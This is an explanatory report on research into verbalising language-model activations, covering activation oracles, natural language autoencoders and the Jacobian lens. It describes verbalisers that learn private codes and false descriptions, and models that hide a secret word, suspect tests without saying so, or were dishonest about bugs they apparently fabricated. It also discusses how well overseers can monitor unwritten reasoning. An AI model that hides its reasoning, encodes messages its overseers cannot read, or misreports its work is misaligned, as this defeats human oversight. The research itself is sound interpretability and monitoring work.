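Suppose we give an oracle the activation at the last full stop of the text about Greg and Laura, ask for Greg's job, and get the answer "nurse". The oracle may have read the model's representation of Greg as a nurse, or it may have recovered the words "Greg is a nurse" from the activation and answered from those. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls the second process text inversion and finds that it explains many apparent successes. The oracles' answers were also often too vague to disprove, and confidently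 false when the researchers pressed for details. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training data that makes text inversion less useful.

### Does the answer come from the activation?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested verbalisers on questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. They also gave Llama 3.1 8B the text and the question but no activations. It got 64% right on average, the same as a verbaliser trained with LatentQA. Patchscopes got 38%. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbaliser has found anything in the activations beyond the text.

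Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people, so that it had information the verbaliser lacked. When the biographies followed stereotypes about names, the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and when they invented the countries too, it was never right. They also trained a verbaliser on the biographies and used it on a target that hadn't been trained on them. The verbaliser was still right up to 45% of the time, depending on the question, so it must have been using information from its own training.

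The experiment is weaker evidence that verbalisers don't use the information in the activations. In a version where both models had learned the biographies, a linear probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18–38% of the time, about as often as the verbalisers. The activations may have held little information about these people that any simple method could extract.

Li and colleagues also found that verbalisers mostly failed to read activations from a different family of models. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) addresses this by training an adapter that converts one model's activations into vectors another model can process. With an adapter, a small Qwen model answered questions about Llama's activations nearly as well as Llama did. This suggests that the content the verbaliser reads isn't specific to one model's way of representing it, although both models could have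 been recovering the input text.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Training on questions limits researchers to properties they have already thought of. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this by using the activation itself to check the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a similar one and described it in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

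An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The first becomes the verbaliser. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector, and it writes a few short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one from which the activation came. It reads the description and converts its own final vector into an estimate of the original activation. If $h$ is the original and $\hat h$ the estimate, training reduces the average squared error, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

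$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

An untrained verbaliser outputs nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never processed such an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. It isn't given the activations, so its lists are guesses about what they contain. The verbaliser learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the lists. This gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4.

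Reinforcement learning then replaces training on Claude's guesses. The verbaliser receives a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor make better copies of the activation, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from how it wrote before. FVE rises to 0.6–0.8. In some early runs without a warm start, FVE rose even as the descriptions turned into garbled text, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are readable or true.

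A small example shows what raises the score. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 3 for a nurse and −3 for a physicist, and the second is 1 for Greg and −1 for Laura. If all four combinations are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0), and the average squared distance from it is 3² + 1² = 10. The table compares four verbalisers on the text "Greg is a nurse", assuming each reconstructor has learned to reconstruct activations as accurately as its descriptions allow.

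| How the verbaliser behaves | Its description | Rebuilt activation | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right name and job | "Greg is a nurse" | (3, 1) | 1 |
| Gives only the job | "Someone is a nurse" | (3, 0) | 0.9 |
| Gives the right job and a random name | "Greg is a nurse" or "Laura is a nurse" | (3, 0) | 0.9 |
| Gives the right job and always swaps the names | "Laura is a nurse" | (3, 1) | 1 |

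The third verbaliser scores no worse than the second, although half of its descriptions are false, because the reconstructor has learned to ignore the name and a wrong name doesn't lower the score. The fourth gets a perfect score although all of its descriptions are false, because the reconstructor has learned to map "Laura" to Greg.

### Paraphrases, translations and edits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting them to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, as expected, because that removes information. These results are good evidence against codes that depend on word choice or order. But the tests would not detect the fourth verbaliser in the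 table, because a French translation of "Laura is a nurse" still contains the wrong name.

They also tested whether editing descriptions could change the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The verbaliser's description of the activation at the token ending the formula included the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector.

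The edit mentions a penalty for even numbers, so it doesn't affect the answer just by making an edited-in word more likely. That effect could explain an earlier test, in which changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed the rhyme in a poem about half the time. However, the even-number result was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model. The experiment also tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbaliser, because the difference between the rebuilt activations might have worked just as well if a researcher had written both descriptions by hand.

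### True themes and false details

Anyone can check many of the descriptions' claims against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser correctly identified the subject but also named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention.

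Most false claims were at least related to the text. True claims were more likely to reappear in descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but neither pattern reliably showed whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes, which this report calls the gist.

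Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check. In a safety test where Claude could have blackmailed an engineer, it declined without mentioning any suspicion, but one description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports that descriptions showed similar signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a widely used coding test and in less than 1% of real conversations. The verbaliser is a copy of Claude, so it might recognise a test from the text it can recover from the activations. But the signs also became more common when researchers steered the model towards representing that it was being tested, and less common when they steered it away from this. Because the prompts were the same, this is better evidence that the verbaliser responds to the activations.

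Another test uses models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers trained on the original models, before this training, to twelve such models, and the descriptions named the secret word at 14–27% of token positions. The hints alone might have revealed some of these words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used verbalisers to describe the difference between the altered and original models' activations, which should cancel much of what the two have in common. These descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

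### A verbaliser that started with falsehoods

An experiment published in August 2026 tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. The researchers trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another for which Claude had written false statements related to each text. When the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

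| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up almost equally good at rebuilding activations, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful. False statements that vary with the text can help distinguish one activation from another, but training removed material that was merely useless. When Claude added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every description, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to tell activations apart.

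Much of the reconstruction seems to have depended on a few true words. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods, and an activation usually contains a lot of information about its own token. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. *Some observations about NLA explanations* also found that this paragraph mattered more than the other two, but *NLA thought anchors* found that the first sentence mattered most when a model was answering questions, so the pattern may depend on the task.

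These were small NLAs, trained on 20,000 documents. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced true claims far more often, yet its FVE was only 0.61, so FVE can't be used to rank NLAs by how often their claims are true.

### Gist and private codes

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in descriptions from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. If a claim helps to reconstruct the activation, replacing it with a false alternative should make the reconstruction worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims passed this test. In a control, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation just 28% of the time, but even if it missed claims at the same rate, fewer than 10% of them would have mattered to the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, while masking their content words ruined the reconstructions, so the reconstructor seems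 to have relied on the general meaning, much like the table's example of a reconstructor that ignored the name.

Details that matter little individually may matter together. In another experiment, on Qwen3.6-27B, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered FVE by 0.22, while replacing its topics and style lowered it by 0.07. About 90% of these details were false, but a false detail can still be informative. For example, "James" in place of "Mike" could help the reconstructor by indicating that the text contains a man's name.

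Dingeto also found codes like the one that swaps Greg and Laura, using small models trained on stories with a fixed template, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false words. In one case the pair used a claim about something the model had not yet read, which the activation could not have represented. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, changing those false words had much less effect on the copy, while changing true ones still mattered. This is a better test for private codes than translation into French, because the new reconstructor has to rely on what the words normally mean.

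As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the target model to predict text and, at the same time, to produce activations from which small linear classifiers can read chosen facts. In the artificial setting, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, a verbaliser's statements about which words had appeared were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% without the extra training. A probe still identified those words more reliably than the verbaliser did.

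This method makes chosen content easier to express, so it can't show how much of an ordinary model's content can be expressed in sentences. It may not give the model new content in Harding's sense. Altering the activations barely changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that the model stored the facts without using them.

### Information the description leaves out

A description can also be true and still miss something in the activation. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, asked two models survey questions with and without social pressure, such as a statement that most people chose option C. Sood then used simple classifiers to try to recover three things from the NLA's descriptions. In the scores below, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, and each range covers the conditions that Sood could measure.

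| What the classifier tried to recover | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer the model chose | at least 0.98 |
| The direction of the pressure | 0.81–0.92 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

For one kind of pressure, a probe trained on the activations scored 0.86 on the last question, compared with 0.58 for the descriptions. The activations therefore contained relevant information that the descriptions lacked. Sood then added a sentence stating whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence improved the copy no more than a false one, so training did not reward the verbaliser for including it. We don't know whether the model itself uses this information, but if it does, the descriptions were not exact.

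### Answering with an example

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model that takes an activation or a direction and writes a text meant to make the target model produce a similar vector. To check the text, one runs the target model on it and measures the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the original, which is 1 when the two point the same way. No second network has to interpret the text, so the model cannot develop a private code with one.

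For activations from Qwen3.6-27B, the generated texts reached a similarity of 0.80 on the first attempt and 0.87 for the best of 64 attempts. The best match found in 10 million tokens of existing text reached 0.60. NLA descriptions reached 0.64–0.74 by the same measure, although they are meant to describe an activation, not to reproduce it when the target model reads them. One original text was about a ration book in a drawer and letters that stopped coming after a telegram. It never mentioned war, but the generated text was about a woman who "didn't speak of the war".

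De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue that an example can convey a concept for which nobody has a word, because it only has to be an instance of that concept. This is an advantage over descriptions, but the reader still has to work out which concept the example illustrates. The text about the woman might illustrate war, grief or things kept in drawers. The experimenter can produce more examples to help narrow this down. For one set of steering vectors, a language model given eight examples chose the right concept from ten options 96% of the time, compared with 93% when given NLA descriptions.

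Examples were less useful for stating a general rule. On tests where a concept was implied but never stated, NLAs named it more often. When a language model wrote descriptions of sparse autoencoder features from generated examples, the descriptions covered only 38% of new texts that activated the features, compared with 71% for descriptions based on existing text, because the generated examples were too alike. Another 6.5% of features never responded to any of 64 generated texts. These failures were much more common for features about lists and tables than for features about topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction may not contain enough information about the context in which such a feature is active. If so, verbalisers that receive only the direction should struggle with these features too.

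### Indeterminate or just badly tested?

Reconstruction is a weak test of a verbaliser's descriptions because it doesn't check them against the text the model was reading. Two verbalisers can rebuild an activation equally well while describing it differently, but anyone who reads the text can see that most of the false-start NLA's claims about it are false. Despite the resemblance, this differs from Quine's indeterminacy of translation, in which rival translation manuals fit all the possible evidence.

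Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, similarly argue that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still explain it wrongly, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's finding that the right activation could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one candidate out of 1,000, and they could all be about the last few words of the text.

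The model's misreadings of the text can't explain the false-start results. A claim that is false of the text could in principle accurately describe a model that has misread it. If the activation represented Laura as the nurse, "Laura is a nurse" would be the right description. But if over 99% of the false-start claims accurately described the model's errors, the model would be wrong about almost everything it read, and it could hardly predict text as well as it does. The normal NLA's different claims about the same activations would also have to be mostly wrong.

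One could instead apply Davidson's principle of charity to the verbaliser. If it always writes "Laura" when the activation represents Greg, perhaps "Laura" means Greg in its language, and its descriptions are true. The descriptions would then be exact, but useless to an English reader without a dictionary. Replacing the reconstructor, as Dingeto did, shows when a reader needs such a dictionary.

Better tests can remove much of the disagreement. In the experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, 12% of the names and numbers the verbaliser used were in the text. Rewarding it for using ones that were raised this share to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.41–0.42. The verbaliser therefore did not need the false details to rebuild the activation equally well. Some indeterminacy might remain if two descriptions are both true of the text, rebuild the activation equally well and predict the same behaviour. "Greg is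 a nurse" and "The text describes Greg as a nurse" might be such a pair, but no experiment on verbalisers has yet isolated one.

### What an FVE of 0.7 shows

An FVE of 0.7 means that the average squared error is 30% of what it would be if we always guessed the average activation. The square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so the typical distance between a copy and its original is about 55% of the original's typical distance from the average. The words therefore carry a good deal of information about the activation, but the copy is not close to exact.

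The missing 30% doesn't measure how much content is missing. FVE weighs differences by their size, but content depends on what they represent and how the model uses them. In the example with two numbers, leaving out the name lowered FVE by only 0.1, but the description no longer determined who the nurse was. In a real activation, the links between names and jobs might likewise account for a small part of the variance. Some of the missing 30% may also have no content.

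The shortfall also doesn't rule out better descriptions. The descriptions were under 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE was still rising slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps.

Even an FVE of 1 would not be enough. The reconstructor is built from the target model's own early layers, so if the verbaliser quoted the whole input, the reconstructor could in principle process the quotation and produce almost the same activation. For our example, the description would be "The text is: Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." This description is true and determines the activation, but it contains only what the model read, not how the model interpreted it. The length limit prevents the verbaliser from quoting long texts in full, though descriptions sometimes quote sentences word for word.

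The evidence that sentences can express the gist of an activation is much better, because it doesn't depend on FVE alone. Most claims about themes were true, at least for Claude Opus 4.6, and some descriptions named secret words that the text did not contain. To test whether sentences can express the content exactly, an experimenter could replace the activations with copies that an independent reconstructor built from true descriptions, then ask the model who has which job, how likely its answer is to be right and what text will probably come next. If its answers stayed the same across many such questions, the descriptions would have captured the content that affects those answers, whatever their FVE.

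## What a model can report of its own activations, 2025 to 2026

Verbalisers describe a model's activations from outside. Even if one produced a perfect description, the model itself might be unable to produce the same sentence. A state is *reportable* if the model can state its content when asked, and does so because it is in that state. The second condition matters because a model can often find the right sentence another way. If we ask what it represents about Greg, it could copy the answer from "Greg is a nurse" earlier in the text.

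A state can be expressible even if the model can't report it. The inner ear, for example, sends signals that help people keep their balance, and a physiologist can describe these signals although the people themselves can't. A model's failure to report a state is therefore not evidence that the state is inexpressible. A correct report is evidence that the state is expressible, because the report itself expresses the state's content, at least in gist.

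### What a model is poised to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for reportable states in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They asked which words the model would become more likely to write, now or later, if they changed an activation slightly. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is the tool that Shone and Dunlap used to translate neurons' outputs:

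$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The fraction is a table of how fast each number in the final vector at position t′ changes as we slightly change each number in layer ℓ's vector at position t. The researchers average this table over a thousand short texts and over all positions t′ from t onwards. The model itself uses the table $W_U$ to turn its final vector into a score for every token, so the lens produces a ranked list of tokens for any activation.

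The averaging separates a model's general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one context. Suppose changing the activations in one direction makes "nurse" more likely in most texts, while changing them in another does so only when the next word answers a question about Greg's job. The average keeps the first effect and nearly removes the second.

The lens gives one direction per token, and there are more tokens than dimensions. A sum of enough of these directions could equal almost any activation, so saying that activations are made of words would be trivial. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore count only the part of an activation that can be reproduced by adding a few directions, usually 25 at most, with no negative weights. They call the set of these sums the J-space.

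In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the activations' variance. They represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because many of the directions stand for related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any one time, and only one or two in any single layer. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and mainly the next token in the last few.

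### Swapping concepts

In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the component of the model's activations along the "Soccer" direction with an equal one along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

The same kind of swap changes reasoning that the model never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time. One swap can also affect many questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. These swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 attempts for countries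 but in none of 48 for number words.

Other directions for the same concepts might work equally well, so these results don't show that the lens directions are special. To check, the researchers built concept vectors by averaging activations instead of using the lens. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and the rest, then swapped each separately. The J-space part held only about 6–7% of the variance in the naming test and 10–15% in the reasoning test.

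| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of those vectors | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For naming, success means the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and for the questions, it means the new answer was the most likely one. The last row suggests that the rest of the vector acts mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

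The model also has some control over the J-space. When it had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" ranked first in the lens output at a token in the middle of "crookedly". When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". A concept was present more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was not mentioned.

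### What the model does without it

Other tasks do not use the J-space. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and had it name the language, name a famous author who wrote in that language, or continue the text. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model named French and Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge sentiment and find answers in a passage almost as well as before. Its performance at summarising, translating and writing sonnets also fell well below that of a smaller Claude model, so Anthropic's summary that Claude "still interacted normally" but lost its higher-order functions is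 a little generous.

### How much of this is a workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in people when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues claim only a functional similarity and take no position on whether models have experiences. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, responded with colleagues at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They call the finding a landmark, but also point out that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain the brain's workspace, and that the evidence for sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the J-space is incomplete.

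Patrick Butlin and co-authors, who study the possibility of AI consciousness, accept that some representations are privileged but doubt that these have been shown to form a unified system. The representations might become available for report through several unrelated mechanisms. The lens selects directions for their effect on future words, so it would tend to find influential directions even if they had little else in common.

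Neel Nanda is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, and considers the lens a rough tool for accessing it. He and two colleagues repeated some of the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B. The translation and spelling error tests gave similar results, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the team made a mistake. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This leaves open the less interesting explanation that the directions for France and Paris are similar, so changing one partly changes the other. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against that explanation.

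The lens's main weakness as evidence about expressibility is that it can output only words, so concluding from its output that models think in words would be circular. The table gives better evidence, because vectors built without the lens lost most of their effect once the researchers removed the part that the lens can read.

A list of words also falls short of a sentence. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that "spider", "legs" and "eight" in the lens don't show how the concepts are related, which is the same problem Chalmers raised with "Kill humans". Concepts that take several tokens are also hard to read. In a test where Claude could blackmail an executive, the lens showed only the fragment "black". The researchers therefore trained a model to propose short phrases whose directions add up to the activation, and for a similar scenario it produced "blackmail him by revealing".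 This phrase gives an act and a means, so it is closer to a proposition. On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance after a rescaling that evens out the dimensions.

### Noticing an injected concept

In 2025 Jack Lindsey tested whether models notice concepts that researchers inject into their activations. The researcher tells the model that someone may have implanted a thought, asks whether it detects one, and in some trials adds the vector for a concept. A good result requires the model to name the concept when it is there and to deny detecting anything when it isn't. Without the second requirement, a model that always claims to detect something would appear to introspect.

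Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues adapted this test for the lens. When they injected nothing but began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they injected the direction for "lightning" while the model read the user's message, the model named lightning at that same point in its answer and not before. Under one set of conditions, injected concepts appeared in 54% of reports. The rate fell to 9% when the researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copy J-space content between positions. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate.

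So the injected state helps to cause the report, as reportability requires. But when the researchers write the claim of detection for the model, the test can't measure false alarms. The answer "elephant" looks like a false alarm, but the model had no opportunity to say that it detected nothing. The 54% therefore measures how often the model named concepts rather than how often it noticed them.

Another experiment connects what a model reports with its silent reasoning. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which discussed ethical principles. The training also changed its behavior in later tests without interruptions, where it was more honest about bugs that it had apparently fabricated in earlier work. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed the lens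 directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth". Nanda thinks the result only modestly supports the workspace account, because several theories of how language models work could have predicted it.

### Training a model to explain itself

Training might help a model report states that it otherwise can't. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used other interpretability methods to answer three kinds of question about a model: what a feature responds to, how replacing an activation would change the output, and which words in the prompt mattered. They then trained copies of the model, and other models, to give these answers.

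The feature test used sparse autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B, with their existing labels as the correct answers. A judge model compared each new description with the label. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and cover only features that were not in the training data.

| Who described the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained copy of the target | 76 |
| Trained Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77 |
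| Trained Qwen3-8B | 70 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-70B | 64 |
| The same, after aligning its vectors with the target's | 74 |
| The label of the most similar training feature | 59 |
| Untrained copy of the target, best of five attempts | 40 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. The advantage was larger for whole activations than for features. Predictions based on the descriptions had a correlation of 0.50 with the real activity for the trained copy of the target and 0.21 for Qwen. But Llama-3-8B did as well as the target's own copy on features, and the much larger Llama gained ten points once its vectors matched the target's. Much of the advantage may come from encoding information in a similar way to the target, which may matter more than a model's general ability.

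Because the judge gave partial credit, these scores aren't the share of features described correctly. Every feature in the test had a label, so the scores don't measure how often a trained model would confidently describe a meaningless vector. Training changes only a copy of the target model, and that copy describes the target from outside. This makes the experiment better evidence that sentences can express features than that an ordinary model can report them. The labels usually give only a feature's general meaning, so the experiment can't reveal finer detail.

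### What is in the unreported remainder?

A share of variance is not a share of content, either for the J-space or for verbalisers. So even if the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance, it does not follow that over 90% of what a model represents is beyond words. The remainder probably contains several kinds of thing.

An outside observer can state some of the content in activations even when the lens doesn't show it. When Claude continues text of a fixed width, it has to track the length of the line, which earlier work found on a curve in the activations. The lens shows no numbers during this task, and swapping the directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties doesn't move the line break, but an observer can say that the line has about 46 characters. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared in the lens, the model answered "46", and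 the same swap changed the answer to "65". So a question can make information reportable that the model was already using. Similarly, a past-tense sentence strongly moved a tense probe from which the researchers had removed the J-space component, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Many sparse autoencoder entries outside the J-space also have plain English labels, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

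*Content that only a formula states.* The researchers replaced the vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors:

$$e=(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A$$

In early layers, the activation's position between the two countries varied smoothly with α. From about a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to one country or the other, and switched abruptly at some value of α. At α = 0.3, no country's name describes the early state, but the formula does. The early state may not have content, though, because ordinary text never contains such a mixture, so nothing in training would have led the model to use the values in between to represent anything. The small transformers that track probabilities over hidden states are better candidates for content that only a formula can express, but a sentence can give those probabilities too once somebody has named the states.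 No experiment described here has found a state that a large language model demonstrably uses and that only a formula can express.

Some of the remainder may have no content at all and be only interference between features, like the reading of −0.5 for "physicist" that a nurse produced in the earlier example. Large models probably contain a lot of this interference. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had to allow for it when they measured which neurons read the J-space, because in a crowded stream a neuron's weights inevitably overlap with directions unrelated to its function. Goodfire's finding that a model loses little without its weak neuron activations is consistent with this, but it concerns neurons rather than the residual stream, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the remainder is empty.

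Nobody has measured how much of the remainder each of these accounts for. I suspect the first and last make up most of it, because researchers have found clear examples of expressible content and good reasons to expect interference, while the evidence for content that only a formula can state still comes from small artificial models.

### Unspoken but expressible

Reasoning that a model doesn't write down can still be easy to put into words. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 to "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any steps, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. In another test, an automated tester gave the same model invented search results about Anthropic. As the model read them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", apparently because the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. Its reply didn't mention the results, though it presumably could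 have put this content into a sentence, as a person could.

Writing can also substitute for the J-space. With the most active lens directions removed, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Nanda expects more capable models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make the written steps a less complete record. That would make it harder to monitor models by reading what they write, but it wouldn't show that sentences couldn't express the missing steps.

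The lens may still miss some of those steps. It might not clearly show a plan whose main concept has no single-token name, and a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does. Nanda also raises the case of models that pass vectors to themselves instead of writing out their reasoning. After enough of that training, their representations might drift away from the directions that correspond to words.
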